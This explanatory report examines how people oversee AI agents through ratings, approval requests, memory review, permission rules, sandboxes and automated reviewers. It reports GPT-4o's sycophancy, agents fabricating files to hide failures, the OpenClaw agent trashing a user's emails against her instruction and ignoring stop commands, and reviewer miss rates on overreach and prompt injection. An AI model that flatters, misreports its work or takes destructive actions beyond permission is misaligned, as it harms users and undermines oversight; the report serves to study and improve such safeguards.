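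The case is strong evidence that a developer can misread approval on a large scale, but weaker evidence about the effect of the thumbs data alone. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, and OpenAI presented its explanation as an early assessment. It hasn't published a comparison of otherwise identical models trained with and without the ratings. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, attributes the problem more generally to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI still considers the ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, thinks that using thumbs-up data at all is risky. Both could be right, because a complaint often points to a specific failure, whereas praise may only show that the user enjoyed the answer.

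Other conversation data suggest that praise can be a poor guide. In one of the two collections that Liu and colleagues studied, users sometimes praised a model for going along with harmful requests, to encourage it to continue. *Who's in Charge?* (Mrinank Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) searched more than 500,000 rated interactions with Claude for conversations that could lead people to false beliefs, to value judgments that weren't their own or to actions at odds with their values. For example, Claude might confirm a user's belief in a conspiracy or write a message to an ex-partner that the user sends unchanged. These conversations got a thumbs-up more often than average.

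Ratings were also above average when users had visibly adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had acted on Claude's advice in ways that often led to regret. This suggests that users can rate a conversation lower once they recognise harm, but many may recognise it only after rating the conversation, or never. The comparison is limited because each rating covered a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer.

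Training on human preferences doesn't have to reproduce this bias in full. *Who's in Charge?* also tested a preference model, which scores answers during training by predicting which ones people would prefer. The model was trained to favour honest and harmless answers as well as helpful ones. It then picked the best of up to 32 answers to prompts designed to invite harmful ones. The share of harmful answers didn't fall, but it didn't rise much either. Other training criteria may therefore offset some of the bias in raw ratings, although they didn't remove the problem in this test.

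### Learning from approval clicks

Tapping "Continue" when an agent asks to proceed is another kind of approval. Mitchell and colleagues describe a potential feedback loop in which tired users approve actions without much thought, developers treat those approvals as success, and training then favours whatever gets approved easily. Suppose the shop's agent can describe the order for forty boxes in two ways. One request confidently states the supplier and the total. The other adds that the quantity is ten times the usual. The owner is more likely to refuse when she sees the warning, so training that rewards approval will favour leaving it out. This can happen without anyone intending it, and the approval rate would rise as the requests got worse.

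Evidence supports parts of this loop. Anthropic's experiment showed that people approve most dangerous commands, and the GPT-4o case suggests that training on users' approval can help make a model worse for them. But no published study appears to show that an agent trained on approval clicks learned to write less informative requests, and it isn't clear how much, if at all, developers train on such clicks. Mitchell and colleagues point to research in which agents concealed failures, such as by fabricating files. This research shows that agents can mislead the people who check their work, but not that careless approvals taught them to.

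The step from ratings to approval clicks is plausible, but an approval is weaker evidence of quality. A thumbs-up records that someone liked an answer, while an approval may only mean that the user wanted the task to continue. But actions often have results that a developer can check later, such as a returned delivery or a reversed payment. Mitchell and colleagues would accept approvals as a training signal only if developers audit them against independent measures of how well people are overseeing the agent. In the shop, forty boxes of unsold envelopes would be evidence against the order even though the owner approved it.

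## Keeping an agent's memory accurate

Corrections and mistakes can both outlast a session if the agent saves them to memory. For example, after the owner let one wrong order through, the shop's agent saved the note "usual envelope order: 40 boxes".

### From a conversation to a stored entry

*A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes short-term memory, which holds what the model needs for the current task, from long-term memory, which keeps facts, events and skills for later tasks. The context window, the amount of text a model can process at once, limits short-term memory. Long-term memory can be stored in the model, but ChatGPT and Claude Code also keep it as separate text that the user can at least partly read.

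*MindMemOS* (Liang, Cui et al., 2026) describes a long-term memory system built at Huawei. The system splits a conversation into pieces, and a language model extracts statements that look worth keeping, such as "the owner offers free postage when a parcel is late". The system then compares each statement with related entries already in memory and, depending on what it finds, adds a new entry, strengthens or updates an old one, merges the statement with an old one, or skips it.

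When a new task arrives, the system searches for entries that share words with the request or are close to it in meaning. It adds the best matches to the text the model reads, next to the request. For example, the request "reorder envelopes" brings back the note about forty boxes.

Each of these steps can fail. *DyadMem* (Tao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 language models on 3,065 generated histories of a user working with an agent. Human annotators had first checked what the memory should contain. When given the right entries, the models answered between 79% and 96% of questions correctly. When they had to build and search the memory themselves, the average fell to 48% for open-weight models, which anyone can download, and to 57% for proprietary ones.

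Much of the trouble started at the first step, where the models captured only 15% to 18% of the entries that the annotators expected. This is probably less serious than it sounds, because the reference memory held around 324 entries after an average of 17 sessions, and few users would miss most of them. But an owner who reads through her agent's memory can only check what is there, so she is unlikely to notice an omission.

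The user can intervene at three points. The harness could ask her to approve a new entry before storing it, as it does before placing an order. She can open the list later and edit it. Or she can correct the agent in conversation when it acts on a bad entry. That fixes the current order but may leave the entry in memory. MindMemOS tries to correct the memory too, by searching for the entries related to a correction and updating or deleting them.

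### Why stored mistakes are harder to catch

The owner can at least see the mistake in the request to order forty boxes before any money is spent. But an agent usually writes to memory without pausing, so nobody sees the error being made. The error may do no harm for weeks, until a task matches the entry. By then, the owner may not connect the strange order with something she approved in the spring.

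An agent can also copy a stored mistake into new entries. Suppose it gives a school a 15% discount instead of 5% and saves the invoice as an example of how to bill schools. It then copies the discount onto the next school's invoice and saves that one too. No school is likely to complain. If the owner finds and deletes the original invoice after the agent has saved ten more like it, the agent will still have those ten to copy from.

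*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied this kind of copying in three agents. One answered questions about hospital records by writing code, one planned a car's path, and one identified network attacks from traffic. Each agent saved its past tasks along with what it had done, and retrieved one to four similar tasks as examples for each new one. Most of the experiments used GPT-4o-mini.

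The more closely a new task resembled a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output. Xiong and colleagues call this experience-following, and they saw the same pattern with two stronger models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. Experience-following helps when the stored work is good and hurts when it isn't, so they compared four rules for deciding what to store. The table gives the share of tasks each agent got right.

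| What the agent added to memory | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond its first 100 to 180 examples | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every task | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Tasks that a language model judged good | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Tasks that passed a check against the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

The hospital and driving agents performed worse when they stored every task than when they stored nothing new, even though storing every task grew their memories to more than ten times the original size. The network agent's performance hardly changed.

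To isolate the effect of errors, Xiong and colleagues reran the driving agent with the same retrieved tasks but replaced its stored outputs with correct ones. The agent did better with the corrected memory from the start. The gap kept growing when the ordinary agent stored everything or relied on a language model's judgment, as one would expect if errors were causing more errors. With strict checking, the gap gradually disappeared.

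Deleting entries also helped, provided the judge was good. Xiong and colleagues removed records that the agent had retrieved several times with poor results on average. With strict checking, this raised the three scores to 42.7%, 51.8% and 67.7%. When they also removed rarely used records, the hospital agent kept only 248 records instead of 1,012 and still scored 42.9%. But when a language model judged the results, deletion lowered the network agent's score from 60.7% to 53.1% and the driving agent's from 37.0% to 34.0%, apparently because it removed useful examples.

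Xiong and colleagues call the strict rule "human evaluation", but they simulated the human by comparing each output with the known correct answer, so the reviewer never made a mistake. The strict results are therefore closer to the best a user could achieve by curating memory, and a hurried shop owner would do worse. The records were also complete worked examples. An agent may well follow a short note like "usual envelope order: 40 boxes" just as faithfully, but the study didn't test that.

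### Facts that expire and rules that reach too far

Some entries are right when the agent writes them but become wrong later. *Is Agent Memory a Database?* (Orogat, 2026) gives the example of a project deadline that moves from 15 March to 20 April. The memory system adds the new date but keeps the old one. Both entries match the question "What is the deadline?", so the agent may answer with either. If the system later deletes its oldest entries to make room, it can lose both dates and keep a note about lunch preferences.

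Existing systems handle such conflicts differently. According to Orogat, Mem0 overwrites the old fact, which destroys the evidence of what changed. Zep keeps the old fact but marks it as no longer valid. Neither revises other entries that depended on the old fact. If the stationery supplier moves its cut-off for next-day delivery from four o'clock to two, the agent might update that entry but keep a separate instruction to send orders at three.

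Orogat's paper mainly proposes a new kind of memory system, with a prototype to show that it is feasible. It asserts that ChatGPT and Claude still present outdated facts as current, but it doesn't measure how often.

An agent can also store an instruction accurately and still apply it to the wrong things. The owner reads a draft email to a customer and types "keep it short". She may mean only this email, because the customer is in a hurry. She may also mean all emails to customers, or everything the agent writes for her, including the monthly stock report. If the agent applies the instruction to everything, the stock report loses detail she needs, and she might never connect the missing detail with her remark about an email.

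MindMemOS searches recent sessions for corrections and sorts them into three groups. It doesn't store a *task-temporary* correction as a new entry, though it may use one to remove an older entry that wrongly preserved a one-off request. It stores a *scenario-specific* correction together with the condition under which it applies, such as "in emails to customers". It stores a *long-term* correction as a general preference or fact. The categories are sensible, but a correction like "keep it short" could belong in any of them, and the system has to infer which from the surrounding conversation.

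The published evidence for this part of MindMemOS is a single example. For a benchmark question, the system had to predict which invitation a woman would accept on a free Saturday afternoon. It first chose board games with two or three friends. After processing corrective remarks from her earlier conversations, it chose the right answer, a one-on-one coffee that she could leave whenever she liked. It had also stored advice on how to explain her preferences to friends, and limited that advice to conversations on the subject. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that one case can't establish a general improvement. The example also doesn't show how often the system puts a correction in the right group, which the shop owner would need to know.

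### An instruction lost in a full inbox

Short-term memory can also fail, sometimes within a single task. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, gave an open-source agent called OpenClaw access to her email. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox.

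Her real inbox was much larger, and it filled the context window. OpenClaw then ran compaction, which compresses the earlier part of a session so that the agent can continue. Yue reported that her instruction was lost in the process. The agent trashed and archived hundreds of emails. The Indian Express' *When AI agents misfire* describes screenshots in which she repeatedly told it to stop and it carried on. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer to shut it down.

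Yue's own explanation is plausible but not certain. When she later asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction, it said that it did and that it had violated the instruction, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*. That reply is poor evidence against her explanation, because her question had restated the instruction. She had also tried to delete every instruction to be proactive from the agent's files, and thought she might have missed one.

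The agent then wrote the rule into MEMORY.md, its file for lasting notes. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* explains that the contents of this file effectively survive compaction, unlike an instruction typed into the chat. This should prevent the same loss, but the rule still works only if the model follows it. A permission rule in the harness that blocks deletion without approval works even if the model has lost all its instructions. Memory is a reasonable place to store how the owner likes her emails to open, but it is not reliable enough to be the only safeguard against emptying her inbox.

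Weeks of success on the test inbox had also falsely reassured Yue, who later called the episode a "rookie mistake" and said she had become overconfident. The small inbox had apparently never triggered compaction, so it couldn't have revealed the problem.

### Ten hours of reading

Reading every entry is the obvious way to keep an agent's memory accurate, but it is slow, and people tend to miss rare errors. Suppose the shop's agent writes five entries a day. After a year it has 1,825, and if 5% were wrong when the agent wrote them, about 91 contain an error. At 20 seconds each, the owner needs about ten hours to read them all. For every wrong entry she reaches, she spends a little over six minutes reading correct ones.

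Correct entries can also go out of date. Suppose each has a 20% chance of doing so within a year. At the end of the year, the entries are six months old on average, so about 10% of the correct ones, or 180, have expired. This brings the total to about 270 bad entries, or roughly one in seven.

She could spread the work out by checking each day's five entries, which takes less than two minutes. She could then catch entries that were wrong from the start, but not those that go out of date later. To catch those too, she would have to reread old entries, and rereading the whole list at the end of every month would take about 66 hours a year.

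Data from real users suggest that the assumed error rate is reasonable, at least for a chatbot. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, analysed 2,050 memory entries from ChatGPT histories that 80 people donated. A language model compared the entries with what the users wrote, and rated 4% as unsupported and another 5% as only weakly supported. For instance, one user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT stored that the user likes Nirvana. Some of the unsupported entries may have been correct, because the rating model couldn't see files that users had uploaded.

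The 80 people in the study accumulated far fewer than five entries a day. Only 65 had any entries, and those 65 averaged about 32, although everyone had used ChatGPT actively for at least 90 days. At that rate of at most about one entry every three days, a user could read a year's entries in under 45 minutes. An agent that saves a record of every task, like those in Xiong and colleagues' experiments, could easily exceed five a day. The reading burden therefore depends heavily on what the developer chooses to store.

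Dash and colleagues found that users had explicitly requested only 84 of the 2,050 entries (4%), using phrases such as "remember" or "note that". Those requests came from 25 people. The researchers searched for set phrases, so they may have missed some indirect requests. Even so, ChatGPT had clearly created most of the entries without being asked, which OpenAI's policy allows when a detail might be useful later. Users have little reason to look for entries they never requested.

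Some of the contents would also be hard to check. About half of the entries (52%) described the user's state of mind, mostly wishes and goals but also emotions and beliefs. The owner can check a quantity against an old invoice, but she has no document to confirm an entry saying that she fears failure in major career decisions, which may have been true only on the day she wrote about it.

Dash and colleagues examined what ChatGPT stored, but not whether users had opened the list, understood it or changed it. In the interviews described earlier, most of the inexperienced users hadn't known they could give an AI system feedback. They probably knew no more about its memory settings, but the interviews didn't cover those.

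Memory settings are easy to misunderstand. OpenAI keeps a saved memory until the user tells ChatGPT to forget it or deletes it in the settings. Deleting the conversation it came from or switching off saved memories doesn't remove it. ChatGPT can also draw on past conversations directly, and OpenAI notes that this information can change as ChatGPT updates what is most useful to remember. If the user switches off this second kind of memory, OpenAI schedules the information for deletion within 30 days but keeps the original chats.

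According to a guide by AI Toolbox, which its publisher checked against OpenAI's help pages in September 2026, users can read and correct a summary of ChatGPT's memory of them, but the summary may not include everything ChatGPT can refer to. A user who reads the whole summary may therefore still not see the entry that causes a problem.

### Ways to reduce the checking

Developers can make memory entries easier to check, remove bad ones automatically, or ask the user about only some of them. These options catch different errors.

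| Remedy | What it helps with | What it misses | User's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording where an entry came from | Judging an entry, and tracing copies of a mistake | Entries that nobody opens | Less per entry |
| Expiry dates | Facts that go out of date | Entries that were wrong from the start | Little or none |
| Asking only about conflicts | New facts that contradict old ones | A wrong entry with nothing to contradict it | One question per conflict |
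| Confirming an entry at first use | Wrong entries that are about to matter | Entries that expire after the user confirms them | One question per entry used |
| Automatic maintenance | Duplicates and some conflicts | Mistakes that look like updates | None, unless it goes wrong |

The note about forty boxes would be much easier to judge if it included its source. "Usual envelope order: 40 boxes" looks like a settled habit, but adding "based on one order, 3 March" would let the owner see that the agent generalised from a single case. According to AI Toolbox's guide, ChatGPT already offers something similar, with sources under personalised replies.

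Expiry dates suit entries with a natural end, such as "the owner is away until Monday". For most other entries, someone has to guess how long they will stay true. If the entry for the supplier's cut-off time expires after six months, the agent loses a fact that was probably still correct. Orogat describes one system, EverMemOS, that sets expiry dates only on time-bound information about the future and keeps everything else.

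Asking the user only about conflicts means fewer questions, but it catches an error only if something else in memory contradicts it. An earlier entry recording orders of four boxes would make the note about forty look suspicious. If the agent had never recorded a normal order, it would have no reason to question the note.

Confirming entries at first use spares the owner from checking those that never affect anything. If the agent uses only one entry in five during the year, she confirms 365 entries instead of reading all 1,825, and spends about two hours instead of ten. She also sees each entry next to the action it is about to influence, when a mistake is easiest to recognise. However, this gives her another kind of request to answer, and she may approve these as automatically as any other.

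Automatic maintenance takes none of the user's time, and developers have tested it more thoroughly than the Huawei team tested its handling of corrections. MindMemOS runs a process called dreaming between sessions to merge duplicates and resolve contradictions. Liang and colleagues tested dreaming on a benchmark that presents a fact, later contradicts it, and counts the later version as correct. With GPT-5-mini, dreaming raised accuracy from 54.5% to 58.5% and moved about a fifth of the active entries into an archive. With the older GPT-4o-mini, accuracy rose from 37.7% to 45.9%.

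The benchmark treats the latest fact as correct, which is a serious limitation because a system that goes only by date can't reliably distinguish an update from a mistake. In one example, the system had correctly stored that the manga artist Nobuhiro Watsuki is famous for *Rurouni Kenshin*. A later entry credited him with *The Fairly OddParents*, an American cartoon. Dreaming archived the true entry, and the benchmark counted this as a success. In the shop, the same rule would let a recent note about forty boxes replace an older, correct one about four.

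Deletion is even riskier. In Tao and colleagues' test, on average 84% of the deletions proposed by open-weight models and 78% of those proposed by proprietary models were wrong. The dialogues were artificial, and a deletion counted as wrong whenever it didn't match the annotators' choice, so error rates may be lower in practice. They would have to be much lower before an owner could safely leave deletion to the agent. MindMemOS reduces the danger by archiving old entries with a link to whatever replaced them, so a wrong decision doesn't have to be permanent.

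OpenAI uses a process of the same name in ChatGPT. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* cites the company's own figures, in which factual recall rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026 and adherence to preferences rose from 55.3% to 71.3%. These gains are large if they hold up, but recall measures whether ChatGPT can bring back what it should remember, not how many false or outdated entries it keeps.

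Another approach is to prevent unwanted entries. Dash and colleagues built a tool that warns users when a message could lead to a sensitive entry and suggests different wording. For example, it would change "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" to a general question about strategies for quitting. In their test, more than 94% of the reworded messages no longer linked the sensitive information to the user. But the tool is meant for privacy and is less useful to someone who wants her agent to remember her.

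None of these experiments tested a remedy with users. Xiong and colleagues simulated the human reviewer, Liang and colleagues used benchmarks, Tao and colleagues used generated dialogues, and Dash and colleagues ran their tool on messages that users had already sent. The results show much of what software can do with a memory, but not whether the shop owner would notice a wrong entry when the agent asked her about it. The most promising remedy for her is probably for the agent to show the source of an entry and ask her to confirm it the first time it is used. A prompt such as "Order 40 boxes as usual? Based on one order, 3 March" would show her the number and the reason in time to object, though she would still have to read it.

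## Deciding which requests should reach the user

Every request uses up some of the shop owner's attention, so developers need a way to decide which ones are worth an interruption.

### When an interruption pays

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) treats whether to ask the user as a decision under uncertainty. Its test system, LookOut, scanned the email a person was reading and estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule something. Depending on the estimate, it did nothing, asked, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. A question is less annoying than an unwanted appointment, but it delays someone who wants the appointment, so asking is best when the probability lies between two thresholds. These thresholds depend on the situation. For example, an unwanted action is more disruptive when the user is concentrating on something else, so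 the system should be surer before it acts. LookOut let users set the thresholds themselves.

The same reasoning gives a simple rule for an agent whose next action might be a mistake. It should ask the user when

*p* × *L* × *d* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the action is wrong, *L* is the loss if it is, *d* is the chance that the user catches the mistake, and *c* is the cost of interrupting her. Suppose an order has a 2% chance of being wrong, a wrong order loses $200, and an interruption costs $1 of the owner's time. If she catches 80% of mistakes, asking saves $3.20 on average. If she catches only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, asking saves $0.54, which is less than it costs. She would have to catch at least 25% for the request to pay for itself.

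An order that nobody checks has an expected loss of $4, even when the user is a careless reviewer. When *d* is low, asking is a poor way to reduce that loss, so the developer or the owner should find a better one rather than just let the agent place the order without asking.

| What happens to the order | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| It goes through without a request | $4.00 |
| The owner reviews it and catches 80% of mistakes | $1.80 |
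| The owner reviews it and catches 13.6% of mistakes | $4.46 |
| The agent pays without a request, using a card with a $100 limit | $2.00 at most |

The card limit lets the usual $72 envelope order through and works no matter how tired the owner is. It would also block some legitimate large orders, which the table doesn't show. If no such limit is available and a mistake would be very expensive, the agent can prepare the order and leave the owner to place it.

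The rule is only a rough guide, because it leaves out harmless orders that the owner refuses and treats *c* as fixed, although each request also leaves her less attention for the next one. *p* is the hardest number to get, and it often has to come from the agent itself. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) studies a similar rule for a small model that can hand its work to a stronger one, and shows that the rule works only as well as the small model's estimates of its own success. If the shop's agent puts the chance of a mistake at 0.2% when it is really 2%, it will value even a careful review at only 32 cents and won't ask.

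### Questions only the user can answer

Unlike an approval request, a clarifying question lets the agent get information it lacks, so its value depends on how much the answer could improve the agent's choice. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an agent should ask only if the expected improvement over acting now outweighs the burden on the user.

Take the two similar invoices from the same supplier. Suppose paying a duplicate would lose $90, while leaving a genuine invoice unpaid would cost a $15 late fee. If the agent estimates a 60% chance that the second invoice is a duplicate, its best choice without asking is not to pay, with an expected loss of 40% × $15 = $6. The owner knows how many deliveries arrived, so her answer would remove that loss, and asking is worth taking $1 of her time. If the agent were 95% sure of a duplicate, the expected loss would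 be 75 cents, less than the value of her time, so it should leave the invoice unpaid without asking.

Dong and colleagues had language models estimate the probabilities by listing what the user might want and simulating answers to yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions. Across four tasks, including choosing flights and shopping online, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. But the researchers set in advance how much a question burdens the user and how valuable success is. A shop owner has never put a number on how much an interruption disrupts her work, and the disruption changes when a customer walks in.

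An agent can sometimes find the answer without asking the user. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one user and can each search for missing information, ask for it, or continue with other parts of the task. Each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a delivery note is somewhere in the user's inbox, and each search has a 70% chance of finding it if it is there. The first search has a 42% chance of success, the second 22% and the third 8%, so the agent should soon give up and ask.

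Wang and colleagues also show that an agent can benefit from asking early if it has other work to do while it waits. It can also keep searching for the answer and withdraw the question if it finds it first. Which question the person should answer first depends on all the questions waiting, so no method that scores each agent separately is always best. On 864 invented cases, the average cost of their coordination method was 18% to 31% lower than that of three standard rules for when to ask. The model makes the optimistic assumption that the person's answers are always correct.

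### Whether agents know when to ask

Agents benefit from asking questions but are poor at recognising when they need to. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) removed details from programming tasks and found that models had trouble telling incomplete instructions from complete ones. Interacting with a simulated user improved their performance by up to 74% compared with working alone.

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) built *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, a set of 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five gaps, such as a missing value or two conflicting requirements. An agent could fill a gap only by asking a specific question about it. With all the information supplied, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks within three attempts. When it had to decide what to ask, it solved 39.3%, the best result of the four models tested. GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 86.0% to 5.3%. The test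 is harsh because one unasked question fails the whole task.

Asking everything at the start wouldn't have solved the problem. In the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had only the written request. Similarly, the shop's agent can't ask about a duplicate invoice until it has opened the inbox.

Newer agents still ask too little. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng et al., 2026) tested seven agents on 130 incomplete requests on a simulated iPhone, and gave them a log of 3,051 things the phone's fictional owner had done. The agents could infer some missing details from the log, such as the owner's usual restaurant, but could learn others only by asking, such as how many people were coming tomorrow. Claude Opus 5, the best of the seven, carried out 91.6% of the required actions but got everything right in only 47.7% of tasks.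 It asked an average of 0.35 questions per task, while the average task had 0.89 details that only the user could supply. Sometimes an agent recognised that a detail was missing and guessed. In other cases it never treated the detail as a choice, for example when it left the travel dates that an app had already filled in.

Ning and colleagues then made two of the agents look for gaps and ask about them before starting. The results for Claude Sonnet 5 show both a benefit and a drawback.

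| | Asks when it chooses to | Must look for gaps first |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed correctly | 39.2% | 53.8% |
| User-only details it asked for | 25.7% | 85.0% |
| Requests that addressed a new user-only detail | 60.4% | 42.5% |
| Questions per task | 0.24 | 1.37 |

That is about eight extra questions for each additional task done correctly. Most people would accept that many when booking a flight, but perhaps not when making a playlist.

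Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaCUABench*, got a less encouraging result from a similar change. They had a language model rewrite 74 web tasks in the words of 44 fictional users, such as a retired person or a busy manager, and then play those users. Across nine agents, the average share of requirements met fell from 68.9% with the original instructions to 44.1% with the rewritten ones. The agents asked 609 questions, roughly one for every five runs, and only 24% of them concerned something the user had left out. Requiring GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting didn't raise its score on the rewritten requests, which went from 43.4% to 42.1%.

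The two studies' results probably differ because their agents failed for different reasons. In iPrefBench, many failures came from details the agent could only have learned by asking. Li and colleagues traced only 17% of the cases that lost points to requirements the user had never mentioned. In 60%, the agent attempted what the user asked for but got some of it wrong, and another question wouldn't necessarily fix that. Telling an agent to ask a question is also a cruder instruction than telling it to look for gaps.

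Users who know less about a task may need good questions most. Unmentioned requirements explained 23% of the losses for the simulated older users but only 6% for the simulated experts. The simulations reflect how a model portrays such people, so the figures don't describe real older adults. Li and colleagues also cite a comparison in which simulated users gave more complete information at the start than 451 real people did, so real requests may leave out even more.

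Training can improve an agent's judgment about what to ask and when. Trinh and colleagues trained a mid-sized model to ask more relevant questions, and it also completed more tasks, including in the domain it hadn't trained on. *CLEAT* (2026) describes an agent trained to ask for clarification. It did so for 85.6% of vague instructions and judged correctly whether to ask in about 84% of all cases.

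### Fixed rules and restricted environments

Agents still need controls on harmful actions even if they get better at judging when to ask. Developers and users can reduce the number of approval requests with fixed rules, restricted environments where mistakes do little damage, and automated reviewers.

| Method | Who sets it up | What a non-expert can manage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | The developer supplies defaults; the user or an administrator adds to them | Spending limits, known recipients, and "allow", "ask" or "block" for each app | Can't judge meaning or intent |
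| Restricted environment | Mostly the developer or an administrator | Choosing which folders and accounts to connect | Can't contain emails, orders and payments |
| Automated reviewer | The developer; companies can change its policy | Turning it on and answering the few requests it passes on | Makes mistakes that are hard to predict |

A fixed rule always treats the same input the same way, and a good one can be very simple. The shop owner could require approval for any order over $100 and any payment to a new account number. Those two rules would hold the order for forty boxes and the payment to the forged account until she reviewed them, and would produce few requests because her suppliers rarely change. She could choose them without knowing anything about software, provided the product offers such settings.

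Many things people want from an agent can't be written as permission rules. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined security instructions that programmers had written in plain language for Claude Code, and used a model to judge which of them a built-in permission rule could enforce. The model classified 16.6% as enforceable, but human checkers agreed with only about a third of those classifications, so the true share may be nearer 6%. An instruction such as "never commit secrets" depends on what a file contains, while a permission rule checks only the command or the file's location. Such an instruction works only if the agent follows it.

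Users also write rules that are too broad. OpenAI's researchers found that a sizable minority of colleagues who used its coding agent, Codex, allowed every command beginning with "python". One person had allowed Codex to start a second copy of itself with all checks switched off.

A sandbox is a restricted environment that limits what an agent can reach. By default, Codex can read files, edit those in a chosen folder and run programs on the computer, but it can't use the internet. Programmers don't have to approve each edit in that folder, only actions beyond these limits. Sandboxes need upkeep, however. Anthropic notes that each new capability has to be configured and that anything requiring network access breaks the isolation. Non-experts can hardly do this work, so the developer has to.

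Most of the shop agent's useful work takes effect outside any sandbox. The closest equivalent to a sandbox is to let the agent prepare actions without completing them. It can save emails as drafts and fill a supplier's basket without placing the order. Horvitz similarly recommended that an unsure system do less but do it correctly. The owner still has to check each draft before she sends it, because this method keeps mistakes harmless until then but doesn't find them.

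### Automated reviewers

An automated reviewer can judge cases that no fixed rule anticipates. In Claude Code, most actions don't reach the reviewer. The harness allows reading, searching, edits inside the project folder, and anything covered by the user's narrow rules. It ignores rules broad enough to let the agent run any program. The reviewer judges all other actions, including most commands, web requests and changes elsewhere on the computer.

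The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that they can't persuade the reviewer, and removes tool results because web pages and files may contain hidden instructions. A separate check scans those results and warns the agent about anything suspicious. The reviewer did worse on a test of overreaching actions when Anthropic gave it the full record. Given only the tool calls, it missed fewer of these actions but blocked things that users had clearly asked for.

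A quick check first gives a yes-or-no answer on whether to block the action, leaning towards yes. If the answer is yes, the model reasons through the case before making the final decision. A blocked action doesn't normally interrupt the user, because the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the harness returns control to the user.

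Anthropic reported these error rates in March 2026.

| | Quick check alone | Both steps |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overreaching actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Invented data leaks missed (1,000 cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second step removes nearly all the false alarms but lets more harmful actions through. The 17% is the most relevant miss rate because it comes from real sessions, but it represents only about nine missed actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. In the shop, this would be like treating "deal with the supplier invoices" as permission to pay an account the supplier has never used before.

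If the reviewer did equally well on the shop's 200 daily actions, two of which are harmful, it would stop about 1.7 harmful actions a day and block 0.8 harmless ones. About ten harmful actions a month would get through, compared with around 55 if the owner reviewed everything at the testers' rates. This comparison favours the reviewer, because nobody has shown that it works as well on orders and payments as on code.

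Anthropic has since changed the reviewer, and reports that the reviewer's miss rate on invented attacks fell from 12% to 7% after work with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. Anthropic designed the reviewer never to approve some actions, such as sending private data outside, even if the user asks. By November 2026, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan started with automated review.

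### Comparing flagged sessions

Automated review also did better in Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions, described earlier, with severe unrequested harm in 2.4% of sessions, compared with 6.3% under manual approval. A model scored the harm from 0 to 10, and severe harm, such as deleting rows from a live database, scored at least 7. The gap held at every level of severity. All the sessions came from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data.

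But Anthropic didn't assign the two modes at random, and users who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. Their sessions could then contain more harm even if manual approval prevented some of it.

Looking only at flagged sessions can also distort the comparison, because the rates depend on how many sessions were flagged in each mode. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 63 of them with serious unrequested harm. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 automated ones, including all the harmful ones, the harm rates among flagged sessions would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes were equally safe. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions of each kind it flagged. The comparison could also make the automated mode look less safe than it is, since automated sessions can run longer and so have more chances to go wrong.

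The comparison and the tester experiment together make it likely that automated review is safer than the way most programmers approve commands, but they don't establish how much safer. Randomly assigning new users to one mode or the other and counting harm in all their sessions would measure the difference much better.

### OpenAI's figures for Codex

OpenAI uses a similar reviewer in Codex, but only for actions that would leave the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates the reviewer's effect inside the company with 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after three. Without the reviewer, all 720 would have interrupted someone.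 The sandbox prevented 93% of the possible interruptions before the reviewer was needed, which is a good reason to set one up first.

Trębacz and colleagues also report that the reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had approved. They present this as a measure of convenience. It doesn't measure accuracy, because users approve many actions they should refuse. The reviewer stopped 90.3% of invented cases of overreach. It stopped 99.3% of invented prompt injections in three categories, but 90.2% when the test also included deletions and data tampering. Trębacz and colleagues say most of the additional misses weren't serious enough to block.

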